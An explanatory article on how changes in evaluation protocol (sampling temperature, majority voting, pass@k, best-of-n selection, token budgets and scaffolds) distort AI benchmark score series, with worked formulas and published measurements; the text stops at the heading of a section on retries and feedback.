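# How changes in evaluation protocol distort AI benchmark trends, and how to correct for them

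## What a benchmark score series is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, which are marked by running the model's code against tests. A model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. A score series is the scores of successive models in order of date, usually each model's release date. Most charts of AI progress show such a series as a rising line or staircase.

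A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it was run. Models have mostly improved, but the usual ways of running them have also changed several times since 2020, so a rise in scores can reflect both.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one token, using a method chosen by whoever runs the model, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

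Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives one nearly fixed answer per question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences in numerical precision or in how a server groups requests can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

The alternative is to draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Before drawing, the software adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1 they stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and as T approaches zero the procedure turns into greedy decoding.

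With sampling, a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so its score varies between runs. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives measurements from the development of Olmo 3, an open model family. Across three runs of each of 14 models, the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. MMLU has far more questions, which probably explains most of the difference. As a working rule, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two press releases as noise.

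Every token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can use them when it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting gets models to write out these steps. The first version, in 2022, included a few worked examples with the steps shown in the prompt. Researchers soon found that adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" gave much of the same benefit.

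A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is one whose developer has trained it to reason at length before answering, typically with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. For anyone reading scores, it differs from a prompted model in who controls the reasoning. The person who writes the prompt decides whether a prompted model reasons at all. A reasoning model does so by default, and the person running it mainly decides for how long, often through an effort setting that the developer provides, with levels such as low, high and maximum. Some models, such as Qwen3, blur this distinction because the user can turn their thinking mode off.

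### Model effect and protocol effect

The evaluation protocol is everything about how a score was produced apart from the model and the questions. It includes the prompt, the decoding method, the number of samples and how they are combined, the token budget, any tools, and the scaffold. The token budget is the limit on the tokens, including reasoning tokens, that a model may use on one task. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that runs a model as an agent.

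Even a plain multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures ranging from 0.0 to 1.0. When it tried various prompts and temperatures on one reasoning model, gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain because the test has only 198 questions. Epoch AI says prompts used to matter more on simple tests like this. That fits an earlier study of 20 models on 39 tasks, cited in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), in which rankings frequently reversed when the researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning.

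A score is a function of three things, S(model, questions, protocol). Changes to the questions are the easiest to overlook, because the benchmark keeps its name. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) re-ran a two-year-old test of workplace agents, and GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. The corrections raised the same model's score by eight points but affected at most about 14% of the tasks, some through new wording or answer keys and some through fairer grading.

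Hold the questions fixed, and the change from an old model A under an old protocol to a new model B under a new one splits into two parts:

S(B, new) − S(A, old) = [S(B, new) − S(A, new)] + [S(A, new) − S(A, old)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the difference in score between two models run under the same protocol. The second is the protocol effect, the difference in score between two protocols used on the same model.

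Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) announced a score of 90.04% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, above the previous best of 86.4%, held by GPT-4. The two scores came from different protocols. GPT-4's came from a "5-shot" protocol, in which the prompt contains five worked examples. Gemini Ultra's came from CoT@32, which samples 32 chains of thought and submits the consensus answer if agreement passes a threshold, and otherwise submits a greedy answer generated without any reasoning. The report also gives each model's score under the other protocol.

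| MMLU score | 5-shot | CoT@32 | Protocol effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% | +0.89 points |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% | +6.34 points |
| Model effect | −2.7 points | +2.75 points | |

The headline gain was 3.64 points. Measured under CoT@32, 2.75 of those points are model effect and 0.89 are protocol effect. Measured under 5-shot, Gemini Ultra was the weaker model by 2.7 points and the protocol supplied 6.34. Both sums come to 3.64. They differ because the new protocol did far more for one model than for the other, which means that no single protocol effect exists here to subtract. (A further wrinkle is that the 5-shot figure for GPT-4 was the published one, while Google collected the other through OpenAI's interface in November 2023, so the model behind the two may not have been quite the same.)

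The two headline numbers, 86.4% and 90.04%, give only the total change. Separating the effect of the protocol from the effect of the model requires running a model under both protocols. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call models kept for this purpose "anchor candidates" and recommend running them whenever a benchmark's set-up changes. If the shift is about the same for every anchor and the ranking holds, they would let the maintainers present old and new scores as one linked series. Otherwise, they would treat the scores as two separate series.

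The same position paper offers a caution about where to draw the line between a model and its scaffold. If two firms each enter a complete agent, the scaffold is part of what is being compared, and a better scaffold is a legitimate way to win, but in a series meant to track models, the scaffold is part of the protocol.

### Record series, trend breaks and log-odds

Many charts show a record series, which keeps only the results that beat every earlier one. The scores rise in steps, and each step depends on the protocol used for the new record.

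The maths benchmark MATH had a large step of this kind in June 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model with extra training on technical text, and reported a score of 50.3%, where the best published score had been 6.9%. Minerva's score came from majority voting, which means sampling many answers (64 in this case) and submitting the most frequent one. The same model scored 33.6% with a single greedy answer, so voting accounts for 16.7 of the 43.4 points gained. The old record was also out of date, since davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 19.1% when the team ran it in its own set-up.

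A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a series. It is false if the protocol created it and hidden if the protocol conceals it. Minerva's jump was a real break, since its 33.6% with one greedy answer was still far above any earlier score, but voting made the step on the chart about 60% taller. Voting could also have hidden a later improvement. A model scoring 45% with one greedy answer would have been clearly better than Minerva under the same protocol, but it would not have appeared in the record series because Minerva's score with voting was higher.

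The size of a break is hard to judge in percentage points because the same improvement adds fewer points near 0% and 100%. The usual remedy is to convert scores to log-odds. For a score s between 0 and 1, the log-odds are ln(s/(1−s)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 59% is 0.36 on this scale and a score of 70% is 0.85, a step of about 0.48. The same step from 90% leads only to 93.6%. Both steps multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.6.

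The log-odds scale is undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, and using it assumes that 100% is reachable. Lambert observes that most benchmarks level off at 90% to 95% and that wrong answer keys are a common problem. Near such a ceiling, log-odds will understate a model's gains.

### The usual protocols since 2020

Headline scores no longer come from the first stages of this sequence, but many series still begin with scores from those stages.

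In 2020 language models had no training in following instructions, so a prompt had to include several solved examples so that the model would continue the pattern. For multiple-choice questions, the software computed the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question and counted the most probable option as its answer, instead of having the model write one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used it with a correction for the length of each option on most tasks. On three datasets it used a different correction because that one did better on development data. For free-form answers it used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going at once. By 2022 Lewkowycz and colleagues described one greedy answer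 per problem as the standard method for tasks where the model writes its answer.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the coding benchmark HumanEval and reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The measure came from Kulal and colleagues (2019). The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

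Majority voting, added to chain-of-thought prompting, spread in 2022 and was still used for headline scores at the end of 2023. By then, a single row of a comparison table could mix several protocols. Google's row for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, listed Gemini Ultra at 94.4% with a majority vote over 32 samples, GPT-4 at 92.0% with fine-tuning and five worked examples, Claude 2 at 88.0% with no worked examples, and Inflection-2 at 81.4% with eight.

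Developers gradually adopted zero-shot prompting, which means asking the question without solved examples, as they trained models to follow instructions. The model writes out its reasoning, and software extracts the final answer. Lambert recalls that his team was still mixing prompts with and without examples when it trained its Tülu 3 models in the summer of 2024, and says everyone had moved to zero-shot by early 2025.

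Reasoning models changed evaluation practice again from late 2024. They generally perform best at a temperature above zero, and Qwen's developers tell users in their documentation not to decode greedily. Since sampled scores vary, evaluators commonly average many runs; Epoch AI says 8 to 32 is usual for a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond. Unlike voting, averaging makes a score more precise without raising it. A higher effort setting does raise the score. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on 186 competition maths problems, generated 80 answers to each, and had a second model choose among them. The chosen answers were right 58.1% of the time at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high.

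In the current stage, benchmarks test agents, models that use tools to work through a long task inside a scaffold, under a limit on tokens or time. Scores on software engineering and office work now mostly come from agent runs. Developers still use the older method of scoring answer options by their probability when they check a model early in training, before it can reliably answer in a set format.

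People who never run benchmarks rely on score series. Forecasters extrapolate them to estimate when a model will reach a given score. Index makers combine many series into one number, which then includes the effects of any protocol changes in them. Policy staff judging how fast the field is moving may see only the slope of the finished chart.

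## Voting, pass@k and best-of-n: what each score measures

Suppose an evaluator puts the same question to a model 25 times. There are four common ways to score the answers. The evaluator can mark every answer and take the average, submit the most frequent answer (majority voting), let a selector choose one answer to submit (best-of-n), or count the question as solved if any answer is right (pass@k). Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* that majority voting and best-of-n share the sampling step and differ only in how they pick the final answer.

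All four scores depend on p, the chance that one sampled answer to a question is right, which varies by question. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers from gpt-oss at high effort for each of 3,600 graduate-level questions, and 45.0% of the answers were right. The model got 341 questions right all 80 times and 650 wrong all 80 times. Every scoring rule gives the same result on those 991 questions, so the choice of rule matters only for the other 2,609.

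Model A, an invented example, is tested on ten questions. Its p is 0.95 on four easy questions, 0.6 on three medium ones and 0.1 on three hard ones.

### pass@1 and averaging

pass@1 = mean of p over the questions

Model A's pass@1 is (4 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1) / 10, or 59%. If c of n sampled answers to a question are right, c/n estimates p for that question, and the mean of these fractions across questions estimates pass@1.

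Averaging more runs makes the estimate steadier without raising its expected value, which is 59% for Model A. The standard deviation is about 11 points for one run over its ten questions and about 2 points for the average of 25 runs. A majority vote over the same 25 runs measures how often the most frequent answer is right. On a medium question, a single answer is right 60% of the time, but the most frequent of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time, even if all the wrong answers are identical. With voting, Model A would score about 65%, and with more votes it would approach 70%. A footnote that mentions "25 samples" could refer to either procedure.

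An experiment can also combine voting with averaging over repeated runs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over chains of thought. Its experiments took a vote over 40 answers, repeated this ten times and averaged the results, so each question required 400 answers. Voting raised the scores, and across the repeats the scores on arithmetic tests had a standard deviation of at most half a point.

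The number of samples behind a pass@1 score therefore affects only its precision. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the StarCoder coding model used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through an API. Scores from either sample size estimate the same quantity, but sampling noise is about three times larger with 20. A few runs can be enough to rank models. When Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 model configurations on 120 competition maths questions, the ranking from one run per question had a correlation of 0.967 with the ranking from 80 runs, and the ranking from eight runs had a correlation of 0.992.

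### pass@k

pass@k = mean over questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k independent answers are all wrong. With k = 8, Model A almost certainly gets at least one right answer to every easy and medium question. On a hard question, its chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. The mean chance over the ten questions is 87%.

An evaluator does not know p and has to estimate pass@k from c right answers in n samples, where n is at least k. The unbiased estimator is

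estimated pass@k = mean over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer. With two right answers in ten samples and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain none, so the estimate is 78%. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, as Chen and colleagues showed. If p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 67%. With ten samples, the substitution gives an average of about 59% over many repetitions, while the unbiased estimator averages 67%.

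Applying the formula to a benchmark's overall pass@1 produces a much larger error in the opposite direction, because it treats every question as equally hard. For Model A, it would predict a pass@8 of 99.9% instead of 87%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists the largest Codex model at 28.8% for pass@1 and 46.8% for pass@10 on HumanEval, but the formula would predict a pass@10 of 97%. Converting a published pass@1 into a pass@k requires knowing how p varies across the questions.

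Which of two models scores higher can also depend on k. In the same survey, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 leads Meta's Code-LLaMA-Python-13B by 47.0% to 43.3% at pass@1 but trails it by 74.9% to 77.4% at pass@10. The survey compiled its figures from other publications, so differences in set-up may explain part of the reversal. But a reversal can also occur when the set-ups are identical, because a model with a moderate p on many questions gains more from extra attempts than one with a high p on fewer questions.

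Some evaluators instead measure reliability by how often all k answers are right, which is the mean of p^k. Model A would score 27% at k = 8, since it rarely gets even a medium question right eight times in a row.

### Majority voting

As the number of votes grows, the winner converges on the answer the model is most likely to give. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this by summing the probabilities of all reasoning paths that lead to the same answer. Accuracy under a large vote therefore measures the share of questions on which the model's most probable final answer is right. Greedy decoding does not measure this, because it follows a single path, one token at a time, that may end in a less probable answer.

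Whether voting helps on a question depends on p and on how the wrong answers are distributed. If p is 0.3 and 14 different wrong answers each have a probability of 0.05, a vote over many samples is almost always right. If p is 0.4 and the model gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the vote is almost always wrong. The usual intuition for why voting helps overall, given by Lewkowycz and colleagues, is that a question has many possible wrong answers but typically few ways to express the right one. This holds less well for multiple-choice tests. With four options, the right answer cannot be the most likely one if p is below 0.25, but with free-form answers it can be at a much smaller p.

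With a large vote, Model A gets all four easy questions and all three medium ones right, which adds 1.4 questions to its expected score. It gets the three hard ones wrong, which subtracts 0.3. The net gain of 1.1 questions raises its score from 59% to 70%. This assumes that on each hard question some wrong answer has a probability above 0.1. If the wrong answers were so scattered that each had a probability below 0.1, a large enough vote would get all ten questions right.

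Voting can do worse than a single answer even with few votes. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that when some wrong answer has a probability q greater than the right answer's probability p, a vote over N answers picks the right one with probability below exp(−N(√q − √p)²). On a hard question for Model A where all the wrong answers agree, q is 0.9 and p is 0.1, so a vote over eight answers is right at most about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for a single answer.

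*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows the same division in real data from GSM8K and Countdown, a number puzzle. When most of the sampled answers were right, voting chose the right answer more than 99% of the time, compared with 82% and 85% for an answer picked at random. When most were wrong, voting chose the right answer less than 40% of the time.

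Voting gains level off early because the leading answer usually becomes clear after a moderate number of samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that Minerva reached 97% of its large-vote accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) reports that voting also levels off quickly for small reasoning models on GPQA and AIME 2025, a US school maths contest with 30 questions and whole-number answers. Going from 64 to 256 votes therefore affects a score series much less than going from one answer to 64.

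Voting also requires software to recognise when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues limited the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, because votes can't be counted if every response is worded differently. Two correct programs, for example, rarely match line by line.

Hariri and colleagues prefer the name "plurality voting", since the most frequent answer can win without more than half of the votes. An evaluator who recorded only whether each sample was right can still work out a lower limit for the voting score, because the right answer must win whenever more than half of the samples are right. The evaluator also needs a rule for ties, especially with few samples. Zeng and colleagues weighted the vote toward answers with short solutions, because the reasoning models they tested wrote shorter solutions when they were right than when they were wrong.

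### Best-of-n

Best-of-n replaces the vote with a selector, which may be a set of tests, a scoring model (often called a reward model or verifier) or a simple rule. If s is the chance that the selector submits a right answer when the n samples contain at least one, then

best-of-n = mean over questions of s × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

With a perfect selector, s is 1 and the score equals pass@n. A random selector gives pass@1. Useful selectors give scores in between, and a selector worse than random gives a score below pass@1.

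If Model A's selector picks a right answer nine times in ten whenever one is present, its best-of-8 score is 0.9 × 87%, or about 78%. The table gives the expected number of questions solved under each rule.

| Model A | pass@1 | Large vote | pass@8 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy questions (p = 0.95) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Three medium questions (p = 0.6) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
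| Three hard questions (p = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Score | 59% | 70% | 87% | 78% |

Best-of-8 beats the vote only because of the hard questions. On the easy questions it scores lower than a single answer, because this selector rejects right answers 10% of the time and the model is wrong only 5% of the time. Overall, the selector has to succeed 68% of the time to match pass@1 and 80% of the time to match the vote.

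Drawing more samples can lower accuracy if the method for choosing among them is poor. When Hariri and colleagues submitted the response with the highest average token probability from Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, accuracy fell from 75.6% with one sample to 65.8% with 80. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a score that is far too high. Lewkowycz and colleagues also found that, for Minerva, voting did much better than choosing the answer with the highest likelihood.

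### Measurements from 2022 to 2024

The results below are old, and current models are far stronger than the ones tested. The results are still useful because each shows the same model under two or more evaluation rules.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Majority vote | Another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K (2022) | 56.5% (greedy) | 74.4% (40 samples) | |
| Minerva 62B, MATH (2022) | 27.6% (greedy) | 43.4% (256 samples) | 84.5% (pass@256) |
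| Minerva 540B, MATH (2022) | 33.6% (greedy) | 50.3% (64 samples) | |
| o1, AIME 2024 (2024) | 74% (sampled) | 83% (64 samples) | 93% (best-of-1,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (2024) | 15.9% (sampled) | | 56% (pass@250) |

The result most often associated with voting, Wang and colleagues' PaLM result, was among their largest gains. The same voting procedure raised PaLM's score only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. UL2, a much smaller model, improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Voting added nothing to LaMDA's 8.2% on a puzzle that required joining the last letters of four words. The effect of voting therefore depends on the model and the benchmark, so a correction measured on one pair cannot simply be applied to another.

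Scoring models under different rules can reverse their ranking. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version scored 43.4% with voting, while the version almost nine times larger scored 33.6% with one greedy answer. When both were scored under the same rule, the larger model led by six or seven points.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* announced o1, the company's first reasoning model, in September 2024. It gives three scores for o1 on AIME 2024, equal to 11.1, 12.5 and 13.9 questions out of 15. The highest came from generating 1,000 answers and ranking them with a learned scoring function, so repeating it would require that function as well as the model. One chart showed pass@1 as solid bars and the extra gain from a 64-sample vote as shading, a convention that later became the main issue in a dispute over xAI's chart for its Grok 3 model.

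*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how far pass@k can rise when the number of samples is very large. The paper calls pass@k coverage and distinguishes it from precision, the ability to find the right answers among the samples. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real bugs in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% with one attempt per bug to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, but the two figures measure different things because the 56% counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests.

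On most of the tasks tested, pass@k followed the curve exp(a × k^b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Someone with pass@k scores at several values of k could use such a curve to estimate the scores at values in between. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for one of the Llama models on a set of formal maths proofs.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) scored seven reasoning models on AIME 2025 under five rules to test a verifier they had trained. The verifier is a 32-billion-parameter model that reads a summary of a solution and looks for the first wrong step. Each reasoning model wrote eight solutions per question, and the verifier checked each one 16 times. Best-of-8 submits the answer from the solution that passed the most checks. The verifier-weighted vote weights each solution by the number of checks it passed.

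| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | Vote over 8 | Best-of-8 | Verifier-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.1% | 66.7% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 44.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 57.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 87.1% | 96.7% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
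| gpt-oss-120b | 92.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 95.4% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

For six of the seven models, best-of-8 covered 47% to 64% of the distance from pass@1 to pass@8. For DeepSeek-R1-0528 it covered only 4%, so the same selector helped very little. Best-of-8 beat the plain vote for five models and lost to it for two. Comparing models scored under different rules could also be misleading. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored slightly higher under best-of-8 than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did at pass@1, although it was 17 points behind when both had one attempt.

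With only 30 questions, each is worth 3.3 points, so the differences of a point or so among the strongest models amount to a fraction of a question. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their verifier worked. The label "best-of-8" doesn't include the number of verifier runs, which here was 128 per question. With both solutions and checks increased to 64, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 73.3% under the weighted vote, 6.7 points above plain voting. The best-of-n score moved closer to the plain vote's as the number of solutions grew.

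Other measurements on the same contest are less favourable to voting. In *HERMES* (2025), a vote over five answers raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 49.3% to 58.7%, left DeepSeek-V3.1 at 48.0% and lowered OpenAI's o3-mini from 71.3% to 64.7%. o3-mini's drop is equivalent to two questions and could be chance, since its single-answer score had a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs. The same experiment tested four reward models as selectors for best-of-5. Qwen3-8B scored 18.7% with one answer and between 24.0% and 30.7% with best-of-5, depending on the selector. On 500 problems from MATH, one of the four selectors lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 85.7% to 83.6%.

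Hariri and colleagues compared scoring rules on the same stored answers, so differences between the rules could not come from different samples. For Qwen3-30B on 120 competition questions, voting over 80 answers raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 78.3%, while pass@80 was 91.7%. Newer models generally gain less from parallel samples, as the next section describes.

Hariri and colleagues also tested best-of-80 on 186 contest problems from 2025 and 2026. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, acted as the selector and scored each answer without seeing the solution. When it chose among its own answers, it picked a correct one 86.6% of the time, while pass@80 was 94.6%. The same selector produced the effort scores for gpt-oss-20b in the previous section, where high effort led medium by about six points. On pass@80 the two settings were almost level, at 93.5% and 91.9%. An evaluator who reported only pass@80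 would have missed most of the difference, because pass@80 was already close to its ceiling.

### Why pass@k needs a checker

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k sampled answers, say 80, matches the answer key. A user without the key has to choose among conflicting answers. Pass@k is the score that user would get with a perfect way of checking them, so it is an upper limit on what voting or best-of-k can achieve with the same samples.

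Scores can fall far short of that limit. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 times on each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while accuracy with voting or a reward model rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra samples contained right answers to more of the problems, but those answers were too rare to win a vote, and the reward models failed to pick them out.

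When k is large, lucky guesses can also raise the score. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so some of those successes are probably lucky guesses. For Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that when the model got a problem right only once in 256 samples, the reasoning behind the right answer was faulty about 30% of the time. After correcting for this, they estimated that the true pass@256 of the 62-billion-parameter model was above 68%, compared with the measured 84.5%. With one greedy answer per problem, about 8% of right answers had faulty reasoning.

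Some users do have a checker. A proof assistant such as Lean can verify a formal proof, and a programmer with good tests can run them on each candidate program. Pass@k then measures a success rate the user can obtain. Repeated attempts may even be cheaper. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues solved 29.6% of the bugs with five attempts per bug from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for a total of $10.80, and 26.7% with one attempt per bug from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for $51.

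The benchmark's checker may also differ from the one available to the user. SWE-bench checks each fix with tests from the developers' own repair of the bug. Someone whose bug is still open does not have those tests, and would have to choose among 250 proposed fixes using whatever tests the project already has.

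## Token budgets, retries and scaffolds

A model that runs out of tokens before it writes an answer is marked wrong under every scoring rule. On long tasks, the token budget can change a score as much as voting does.

### When the cap cuts answers off

The most extreme measurement comes from Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). He ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with greedy decoding and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer.

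| Cap (tokens) | Score | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

At a cap of 256 tokens, the score mostly reflects whether the solution fitted. Verma's check is the share of answers that hit the cap. If that share is well above zero, the score does not yet measure what the model can do.

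A cap is also different from the number of tokens a model uses. In a second sweep, Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, and 7 of the 1,319 final answers changed, none of them from wrong to right. Two published scores with very different caps may therefore be comparable if the lower cap was already high enough.

A token cap that is high enough for one model may be too low for another. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept a cap of 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning, wrote no answer, and scored 8.4%, presumably because the software found some right numbers in the unfinished reasoning. Companies that host models may also limit the length of answers. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and that several hosts allow fewer. Other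 hosts cut answers off below the limit they advertise.

### The curve of performance against tokens

The solution to a school maths problem has a typical length, so a token cap can be set safely above it. But an agent looking for a bug can always run another test or try another fix, so no cap is obviously large enough. Its score at a given cap is one point on a curve of the share of tasks solved against tokens spent.

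McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve run by run. Let s be the score a run ends up with (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and let κ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

run's score at budget t = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = mean of these scores over all runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. It solves the task after 0.2 million tokens in the first run, 0.9 million in the second and 6 million in the third, and never solves it in the fourth. Its success rate is 50% at a budget of one million tokens and 75% at 10 million. Because the 50% figure comes from runs with the larger cap, it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller one.

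To tell whether a curve is still rising at the cap, the researchers compare its last point with the point at half the budget:

growth at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so a score that goes from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million is growing at 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5 points. The researchers call growth weak when it is below one point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. That threshold is easy to cross, since with 100 tasks and ten runs of each, four successes in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as rising.

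A curve may be flat either because the model has nothing left to gain from more tokens or because another limit in the protocol, such as a time limit or a step cap, stopped the runs first.

The curve also cannot fall, because a run keeps any credit it has earned. It therefore shows what more tokens can add but not any harm they do.

### The AI Security Institute study

McFadyen and colleagues did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and published it in June 2026. The main experiment covered three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 line (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks were:

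- FrontierMath, research-level maths problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), expert questions from many disciplines, here without the multiple-choice ones
- Terminal-Bench, tasks carried out on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects
- HealthBench, medical conversations that a second model marks against doctors' criteria, here only the hard subset

Every model ran in the same simple scaffold at a high effort setting, five times per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, each submission returned whether the answer was correct, or a partial score on HealthBench. In the other, it returned only a message that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 times, but a run ended early if a second model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

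The budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens counted both what the model read and what it wrote. An agent rereads its history at every step, so this total grows much faster than the text it produces. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could continue.

The table shows the average gain when the budget goes from the typical published level to the study's level, and the spread across models. It pools the two feedback conditions.

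| Benchmark | Tasks | Published budget (tokens) | Study budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

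On FrontierMath and HLE, the spread across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so some models gained far more than others. Each of FrontierMath's twelve tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain there is about 1.4 tasks. The researchers add that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are relative to a budget at the top of the published range. Published SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow between 50 and 250 steps, which the researchers convert to roughly 0.5 million and 16 million tokens. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added almost nothing, but this is little evidence of how a score at 50 steps compares with one at 250.

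For HLE, the published limits count only output tokens, while the study's budget counts all tokens. The study's baseline is therefore somewhat stricter than the published evaluations, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

The researchers also reused results from two cyber security tests that the Institute had run earlier under a similar protocol. One is a set of 71 hacking exercises with a budget of 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested were still improving at the cap. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and three of the five models tested were still improving at the cap. In the main experiment, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench, but they had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

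Few published scores can be placed on such a curve. The team collected 61 sources for scores on these benchmarks, including research papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards, and 42 of them gave no token budget.

### Retries and feedback

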